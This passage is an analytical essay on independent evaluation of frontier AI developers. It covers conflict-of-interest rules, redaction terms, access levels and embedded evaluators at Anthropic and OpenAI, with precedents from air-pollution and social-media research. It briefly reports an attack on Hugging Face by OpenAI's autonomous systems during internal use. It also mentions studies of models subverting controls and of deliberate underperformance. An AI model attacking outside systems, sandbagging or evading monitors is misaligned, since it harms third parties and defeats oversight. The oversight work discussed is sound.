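The institute's best-known test involved a dispute in which one side refused to release data that the other would not take on trust. Researchers at Harvard had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, was 26% higher than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it proposed limits on fine particles, the smallest and most deeply inhaled soot and dust.

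Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard would not publish the participants' records because it had promised them confidentiality, but it agreed to let a team chosen by the institute see them. According to Greenbaum, the EPA, industry and Congress all called for the reanalysis, and the team had access to all the data.

The institute appointed an expert panel to oversee the work, and the panel picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first compared samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then recalculated the published results. It found small errors, including a programming mistake that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time. It estimated the gap between the dirtiest and cleanest cities at 28%, close to the original 26%.

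The team then tested whether the result would hold up under different statistical models and after adding characteristics of people and cities that the first researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths remained in both studies, although it was weaker among better-educated people. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher death rates, so fine particles may not have been the only pollutant responsible. The institute published all of these findings in 2000.

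A reanalysis can catch mistakes, invented records and a conclusion that depends on one convenient model. It is weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat, where someone went to the chimney and took a second reading. Krewski's team used data on the same people and from the same air monitors as the original Harvard study, so if that study had failed to record some cause of death that differed between the cities, the reanalysis would have missed it too.

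### Criticisms of the model

The reanalysis satisfied people who trusted the institute's choice of team, but some opponents of the particle limits never accepted it as a substitute for seeing the data themselves. In 2013 the science committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the underlying records, and the committee's chairman complained of "secret science".

The reanalysis was also slow, coming out three years after the EPA adopted its limits in July 1997. That delay was tolerable for a rule meant to last decades, but most chatbots would be off the market after three years.

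The sponsors also keep some power. They agree on the board, suggest topics, and decide every five years whether to renew the funding. A research committee that wants the institute to survive has a reason to avoid a topic that both sponsors would dislike. The separation of committees is also incomplete. The institute's international and local community programmes have no review committees yet, because they only recently began funding independent research.

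The opposition between the sponsors may be the hardest part to copy. A finding that pleases carmakers will often annoy the EPA, so each side has a reason to watch for favours to the other. A common fund paid for only by AI developers would lack this opposition, so an AI version would need a large funder with opposing interests, such as a regulator or the insurers who would have to pay for harm caused by AI.

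### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing AI evaluation has to a common set of rules. Evaluators wrote it for themselves, and the AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

Under section 2.2, the evaluator confirms that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over it. A developer that supplies a fifth of an evaluator's income wouldn't normally control it, but the evaluator could still fear losing that income. A limit on income, like FAR.AI's 10%, is easier to check and covers more cases.

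The Forum's later letter bans rewards that depend on the findings, but evaluators can still charge a fee. Transluce, for example, allows itself to sell evaluations to developers if both sides disclose the payment, including when the developer shows the result to a regulator.

Section 2.3 requires an evaluator to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly for each evaluation. It includes more specific questions, for example about shares in the developer or its competitors and about staff who work for either.

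The AI Evaluator Forum letter demands that evaluators keep full editorial control. It also asks developers to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. This is useful because a single agreed text can hide that a minority thought the danger was greater.

Finally, AEF-1 has a checklist that helps readers compare evaluations. METR filled it in for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The checklist's usefulness depends on its questions, though, and an evaluator can answer all of them truthfully and still leave a reader with the wrong impression.

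Bak-Coleman makes this point with an invented case. A man helps to found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who works there, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, who is the company's investor, funds the organisation through his charity. While the organisation is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

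If the man were honest, the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts would cover most of it. Specific questions matter because people tend to forget or excuse ties that nobody asks about. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 has about 19 pages and 39 references but doesn't draw on the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the main policy for medical journals takes about a page.

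### Recent jobs and job offers

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who has just left the developer or will start there next month can answer no.

Medical and scientific journals avoid the first problem with a look-back period. The American journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers 36 months.

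Either period would have applied to two of Bak-Coleman's examples. One researcher had left OpenAI for METR by September 2025 and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which was published in May 2026 and covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. Another had advised OpenAI on the persuasion risks of GPT-4o, whose system card came out in 2024, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Both had made their OpenAI work public on their own websites, but readers of the evaluations would have had to look for it.

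In a third example, a member of the team behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was correct because the job had not begun. METR disclosed the talks in the same report's notes on process, and Bak-Coleman's essay links to that disclosure. The checklist question was poorly designed because it didn't cover job talks, though METR was fairly candid about them. But disclosure alone still left a person working on an assessment that could affect whether Anthropic hired them.

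A better question would be whether anyone on the team has worked for, advised or discussed a job with the developer or a competitor in the past 48 months. This is easy to answer, but recusing everyone who says yes would exclude many people, since ChatGPT is only four years old and the window covers nearly the whole history of commercial chatbots. If 10 of an evaluator's 25 technical staff had worked for some developer in that time, barring them from all assessments would remove 40% of the team, and probably the people who best know where a developer keeps records that could embarrass it.

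In a small field, an institution could require staff to disclose ties to a former employer for 48 months after leaving, and to recuse themselves from assessments of that employer for the first 12. Our hypothetical evaluator might then lose two or three people from any one assessment. A colleague without the tie could recheck the work of staff who are past the recusal period but still have to disclose, which takes time but doesn't require hiring anyone.

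Job talks need a stricter rule, because the reward is still to come and the developer controls it. A person who starts such talks should report them at once and leave the assessment. However, a developer could then remove the toughest member of the assessment team by offering that person a job. The contract could prevent this by barring the developer from recruiting anyone on the team until some months after publication. Such a clause would take away some of the staff's bargaining power, and the evaluator would need legal advice, since agreements not to hire can break competition law.

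### Stakes held by competitors

Section 2.2 covers only control by the developer whose system is under evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each control an evaluator of the other's systems without breaching that clause. Each evaluator would only have to disclose any shares the rival held.

Bak-Coleman's real case is Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Goodfire's funding announcement and OpenAI's announcement of its assessors made both relationships public, but it isn't clear from either announcement whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Nobody has shown that the investment affected any of Goodfire's work for OpenAI.

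If a developer's competitor owns a stake in the evaluator, the evaluator might be too harsh, which would help the competitor, or the developer's secrets might leak to the competitor. Leaks worry the developer more than the public, and OpenAI chose Goodfire anyway.

The Forum has partly closed this gap since AEF-1, because the ownership ban in its 2026 letter covers frontier AI companies in general, including competitors. It is less clear whether a minority investment counts as ownership. A rulebook could settle this by setting explicit limits, for example by barring any developer from owning more than 5% of an evaluator or holding a seat on its board.

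If Anthropic still holds a stake above such a limit, OpenAI would lose one of its four assessors. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a softer rule for the treatment guidelines they write together. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a rival product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. Similarly, an AI evaluator with money from a rival developer could run the tests and explain them while someone else decided the report's conclusions. This keeps scarce skills in use, but it works only if whoever decides the conclusions understands the tests well enough to disagree with the evaluator.

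### Family, friends and shared offices

AEF-1 extends its concern about direct shareholdings to those held by spouses, partners and dependants. That wording would not cover an evaluator whose brother runs the developer's safety team.

Other organisations cover more relatives. MAC Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy* counts parents, siblings, children and their partners, grandparents and any relative in the same household. An evaluator could copy that list and cover relatives' jobs as well as their shareholdings, because a sister's career can matter to someone as much as a spouse's shares. The added burden would be modest, since few people have a close relative at any particular developer.

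Friendships are much more common. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

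Accountancy's standard is fair, but AI evaluation is a much smaller field and would struggle to meet it. Accountancy has hundreds of thousands of practitioners, so a firm can usually find one who has never met the client. A ban on friendships in AI evaluation might leave only people who have never worked near a frontier model. It would make more sense to recuse staff who have lived with, dated or closely collaborated with someone whose work they would be judging, and to allow other friendships if staff disclose them privately to one responsible officer. The evaluator could then publish how many people had declared a tie and how many had stepped aside, without giving details of the relationships.

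An organisation can also move out of a shared building. It would have to pay rent and would lose some useful conversations, but it has a control over where it works that it doesn't have over friendships.

### Donors' holdings and future access

Bak-Coleman also objected to donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, a problem not limited to evaluators. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

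Asking donors about their shares is simple, but the rule must define which donors it covers. Transluce's figure for donations from developers' employees includes only donations from people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. It would leave out someone who left Anthropic in May with a fortune in its shares and donated in June.

A tighter rule would cover anyone who gives more than, say, 5% of the evaluator's yearly income and directly holds shares in a developer that it tests. The rule could exempt index funds, and donors could report their holdings in broad bands to keep some privacy. Some donors would still refuse, and evaluators would have to turn down their money. Losing those donations could hurt evaluators, because people who have grown rich from AI are among those most willing to fund AI evaluation.

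A trading rule for the donor's own staff is less useful here because it doesn't show readers whose wealth paid for an evaluation. Coefficient Giving, for example, bars its team members from trading in companies on a restricted list, which prevents them from profiting from what they learn.

Disclosure does even less about the hope of future access, since every evaluator has that hope and readers already know it. Only a change in the terms of access would reduce the pressure this hope puts on evaluators. A contract could guarantee access for two years, long enough for several reports, and require a developer that ends it early to give its reasons publicly. The evaluator would publish the contract's end date with each report, so that readers could see whether the report came out shortly before a renewal. Developers could no longer drop an incompetent evaluator quietly, and might sign fewer contracts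 as a result. Rotating evaluators would not remove the pressure either, because there are so few that the same ones would return within a few years, and they would still want to be invited back.

### The policies of Transluce and Epoch AI

Transluce goes further than AEF-1's checklist. Its policy applies to board members and supervised contractors as well as employees. They must all report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to inform the public. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, cannot evaluate its systems. Transluce can deal with lesser ties by recusal or extra scrutiny. Funders have no editorial control and may not forbid Transluce to study a subject. Transluce itself owns no shares in developers.

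It also reports funding from the developer's immediate competitors, and from their employees, alongside each result, where readers need it. But the policy has no look-back period and no numerical threshold for a significant financial interest. A threshold would spare staff from having to decide whether their own shares are large enough to matter.

Epoch AI's *Support us* page takes a looser approach. It lists questions Epoch considers when choosing partners, including whether the partner will be making important decisions about AI, whether the project will deepen understanding of AI, and whether Epoch will release the work publicly. Epoch says it prioritises projects with public output. These are sensible ways to choose work, but they still allow Epoch to accept projects without public output.

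A measurement institution could allow private projects and still publish a list of their clients, subjects and reasons for secrecy. It should also give contributors this information. According to AINews, some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch's FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI had special access to the test.

### Reviewing a draft without a veto

A developer that opens its records to an outside evaluator will want to read the draft report before anyone else does. It may have good reasons, since the draft could contain a customer's private messages, a method that competitors would copy, or instructions for getting around a safeguard. Evaluators prepare for this well before they start writing. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few insiders may see.

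In a review for confidential information, the developer can ask the evaluator to remove particular facts, but the evaluator still decides what to conclude and whether to publish. A veto lets the developer stop the report or change its conclusion. The two can look alike in a contract. For example, if the developer may remove any non-public information and the evaluator has spent two months reading non-public records, the developer could remove almost every sentence of the report.

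METR accepted roughly those terms for its assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

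Under the same terms, METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been harsher in its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

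METR could even correct the impression left by a public number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

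So Anthropic's redactions did not amount to a veto in these cases. But readers have to take METR's word for how the hidden evidence supports the conclusions, and METR has to stay on good terms with the company that hid it. A contract could narrow the developer's power considerably:

- The developer has ten working days to mark passages. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes.
- Each request cites a reason from a short agreed list, such as personal data, trade secrets or security. Embarrassment is not on the list.
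- The developer cannot redact the conclusions or the evaluator's confidence in them.
- The evaluator replaces each cut with a description of what was there and says which findings relied on it.
- If the two sides disagree, someone they both accepted before the work began reads the original passage and decides.

The last term is the most expensive because the referee would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real trade secret from a fact that is merely embarrassing, and could not be seeking work from either side. A few such people could serve the whole field, since disputes should be rare once both sides know that someone will settle them.

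For the most important findings, a stronger remedy is to have a second team repeat the analysis, as in the Six Cities case. The developer could give access to the redacted evidence to a team chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator, and that team would publish whether it reached the same conclusion. Harvard kept its participants' records private this way while allowing an independent check of its result.

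## Getting access to AI systems and company data

Developers decide how much access most evaluators get, which limits what even an honest evaluator can conclude. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model can help someone break into a company's computer network. It types 200 requests into the public chatbot, which refuses them all. The laboratory can report that the product refused those requests on those days, but it can't tell whether the underlying model lacks the skill or only refuses to help.

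### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators can test the public product without permission, and doing so measures the system people use. It is a weaker test of dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how fast an account can send requests may leave an evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics. Any dangerous ability the evaluator finds is also already available to the public.

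Testing a model before its release solves the timing problem if the evaluator gets enough time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that short can reveal real dangers, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

To learn whether the model in the example has the skill, the laboratory needs a version without safeguards. The developer trains this version not to refuse and runs it with its filters off. If it breaks into a practice network, the laboratory knows that only the safeguards keep the skill from the public. The laboratory then has to test the ordinary version to find out how well the safeguards work. The model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, can help show whether a failure was a refusal, deliberate underperformance or a real inability.

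Rare behaviour is hard to detect from outputs alone. If a model produces a working attack once in every 1,000 attempts, a laboratory that tries 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing one. It would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Partial access to the model's internals can help. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can calculate how likely a short, fixed answer is, even if the model never produces it during testing. With full access, the evaluator can also check whether a little further training reveals a hidden ability.

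*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the nonprofit Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. The paper's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack occurred well before the final version of the model existed, so testing that version could not have caught it. To study such risks, an evaluator needs access to company records and conversations with staff.

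### Two scales for access

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code does not specify what this access involves in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of the three standards, based on their own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change.

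| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs, read outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals and further training | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

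Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader still has to take on trust after an audit. At AAL-1, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company.

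They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, which involves continuous checking, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. In their view, no current evaluator can promise that.

An evaluation can rate high on one scale and low on the other. An evaluator with full access to one model's internals has reached AL3, but if it can't find out whether the company is also running a more capable model, its conclusions about the company may warrant no more than AAL-1.

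### Security and privacy

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it, get around its safeguards, expose information by accident, steal an evaluator's login or keep access after the work ends. Google supported the project, and developers benefit from a long list of risks, but evaluators also took part in the project's workshops.

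Attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that in March someone stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

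Even an honest evaluator can leak confidential information. Charnock and colleagues note that a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and that someone who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Many of the remedies are standard in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not copy them. A controlled interface can let evaluators run tests on a model's internals without handing over the model. A secure enclave is a sealed-off computing environment that can run the evaluator's test on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Current enclaves need all parties online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that a calculation was done as stated, can keep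 the model secret but are still too slow for routine use on very large models.

People whose conversations a developer has recorded never agreed to let an outsider read them. The developer could run the evaluator's counting program on the conversations and release only totals, with a little random noise added to hide any individual. If 2,000 of 20,000 crisis conversations lacked a helpline number, an error of 20 either way would change the 10% failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The same noise would make a count of 12 conversations from one small town useless. The evaluator would also have to trust the developer to run the program on the right records.

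Technical protections don't help when the evidence itself is the secret, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. An enclave could have protected the underlying files, but any published explanation of how Anthropic had sped up its research would still have given competitors the information they wanted.

### The promises of September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face made the case for giving outsiders access much stronger. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

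The comparison with banks overstates METR's authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, as SE Gyges objected.

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter of minimum conditions, with more than 100 signatories. Besides the rules on ownership, payment and editorial control, the forum asks for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including the systems, data and offices that senior staff would use for a similar risk assessment. Evaluators should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one and contact the board directly. Companies could redact only to protect a short list of critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

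Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Outsiders can see the scores of released models, but not how much computing power or how many staff it took to build them.

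METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied staff surveys, benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

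METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

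That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR could not determine which explanation was correct.

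The internal data were most useful for ruling out faster growth in computing power as an explanation for the speed-up, a conclusion METR was confident in. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so a pace of 1.9 would fall to about 1.2 without AI's help. It called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted would not have settled every question. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

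Later accounts left out most of these qualifications. A summary of the story by AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, less than a year away. Extrapolating from 1.4 would give a much less dramatic result.

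The access was still useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. By autumn, METR could set its own questions and check the answers against data on computing power and staffing. The assessment has some features of AAL-2, although it covered only one risk, not the whole company.

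### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
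- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

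Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI chooses which tests and models Transluce sees and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may ask for more, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which comes close to what the Forum requested in its letter.

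Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

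Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo Research is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But some facts about a company, such as whether managers dismiss warnings, are hard to learn except from what people say.

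The most damaging restriction is probably the ban on Transluce publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models Apollo Research worries about most. The board committee, which has power over OpenAI, will get the full findings and can act on them, but the public will have no way to know whether the committee should have acted.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Adan and colleagues add control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. If a developer chooses the 10,000 documents that an embedded team reads, the team's report is evidence only about those documents until the team can choose some at random. For example, the team could ask for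 a list of every test OpenAI ran in a given month, pick 20 at random and report how many of them OpenAI handed over.

### The 2020 election study

In an earlier case from social science, Facebook, now Meta, agreed in 2020 to let 17 outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during that year's US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the group and chose the other members. Meta covered the costs of the research but did not pay the academics.

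The academics designed the studies together with Meta's researchers. Meta's staff changed what participants saw. They also handled the raw data, because the company would not give outsiders individual users' records. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text of the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

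The team also preregistered the studies, filing its hypotheses and planned analyses before it saw the results. Without such a plan, researchers who measure 30 outcomes can report the three that came out well and drop the rest. Preregistration lets any reader compare the paper with the plan and see whether it omits an outcome that would embarrass the company.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which tested the ranking algorithm that decides which posts people see first. For three months from late September 2020, researchers gave some users, chosen at random, a feed with the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more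 posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which reduced the content that about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third. The experiment found no measurable effect on eight preregistered measures of attitudes, including political polarisation.

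Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the work as adding to research that found little evidence that the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation. The experiments can support only part of that claim, because three months with a different feed can't reverse or measure the effects of a decade with the old one, and the participants' friends kept the ordinary feed throughout.

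### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as an outside observer and interviewed people on both sides. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't think it should be a model for future work between companies and academics. Meta had decided that the project would happen and had a large influence on how it proceeded. The academics could request any relevant data, but they depended on Meta's staff to explain what the company held and couldn't request records they didn't know about.

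A later dispute showed how much this could matter. Around the election, Meta made dozens of emergency changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, including some to Facebook's ranking algorithm. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by roughly a quarter during this period. For part of the study, the comparison group in the feed experiment was therefore using a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

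Suppose, hypothetically, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of what people see in the ranked feed and 3.5% in the chronological one, so the algorithm increases exposure to them. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3% during the experiment, the experiment will find that the algorithm reduces exposure. Even though the random assignment and arithmetic are sound, a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about ordinary months.

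Guess and colleagues stood by their findings and said their paper had warned that results might differ at another time or under another version of the algorithm. Meta said that it had been open about its election measures. Both replies are partly fair, because the measures were public and Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the experiment got the effect on attitudes wrong. But a general warning is much less useful to readers than a statement that the algorithm changed during the study.

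Preregistration could not have prevented this, because it binds only the researchers, and the company can still change the product. A contract for this kind of study could require the company to log every relevant change during the experiment and give the log to the researchers before they write up the results. The same clause would suit studies of chatbots, which developers update far more often than the public notices.

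Company data can also be wrong by accident. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, noticed the problem by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published separately. The error might have lasted for years if Facebook had not published that report.

### Access by right in the European Union

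Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain company data without depending on the company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. For most of the big American platforms, this is the Irish coordinator. The research must help people understand what the law calls systemic risks, such as harm to minors, public health or elections, or assess what the platform is doing about them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep the data safe and promise to publish the results free of charge. A nonprofit measurement institution can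 qualify if research is its main purpose.

If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The platform therefore can't choose which researchers get its data, although the scope of the trade secrets exception is open to dispute.

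The detailed rules took effect only on October 29, 2025. They give the coordinator up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so a researcher may wait four months before the platform gets the request. The rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. This partly addresses the problem Wagner saw, that outsiders can't request data they don't know exists.

Article 40 gives charities and other nonprofit groups, as well as universities, a separate and quicker route to data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. Platforms have resisted this too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making researchers follow burdensome procedures. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

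The right has large gaps for AI. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service, and it was written for studies of how a service affects society. It could plausibly help someone studying how often a designated chatbot shows teenagers a helpline number. It does not entitle anyone to test an unreleased model or interview the engineers who built it.

### Testing without permission

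Most outside testers have only an account, with no contract and no legal right to data. The terms of service may forbid things a tester has to do. For example, a tester probably has to pose as a 14-year-old to test protections for 14-year-olds, but this may break a rule against false account details. The company can close the account or, in principle, sue.

Social media companies have cut off or sued people who study their platforms. In 2021 Facebook shut off the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who were studying political advertising using ads that volunteers saw and shared with them. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". A small research group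 might not have been able to afford the legal bills long enough to win.

American law protects such testers only partly. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear what counts as "security". The policy surely covers testing whether a chatbot leaks passwords, but it may not cover testing whether it flatters depressed teenagers. In October 2024 the government also turned down a request to exempt AI researchers from the copyright law against getting around technical protections, partly because that law did not cause many of the obstacles they had described, such as closed accounts.

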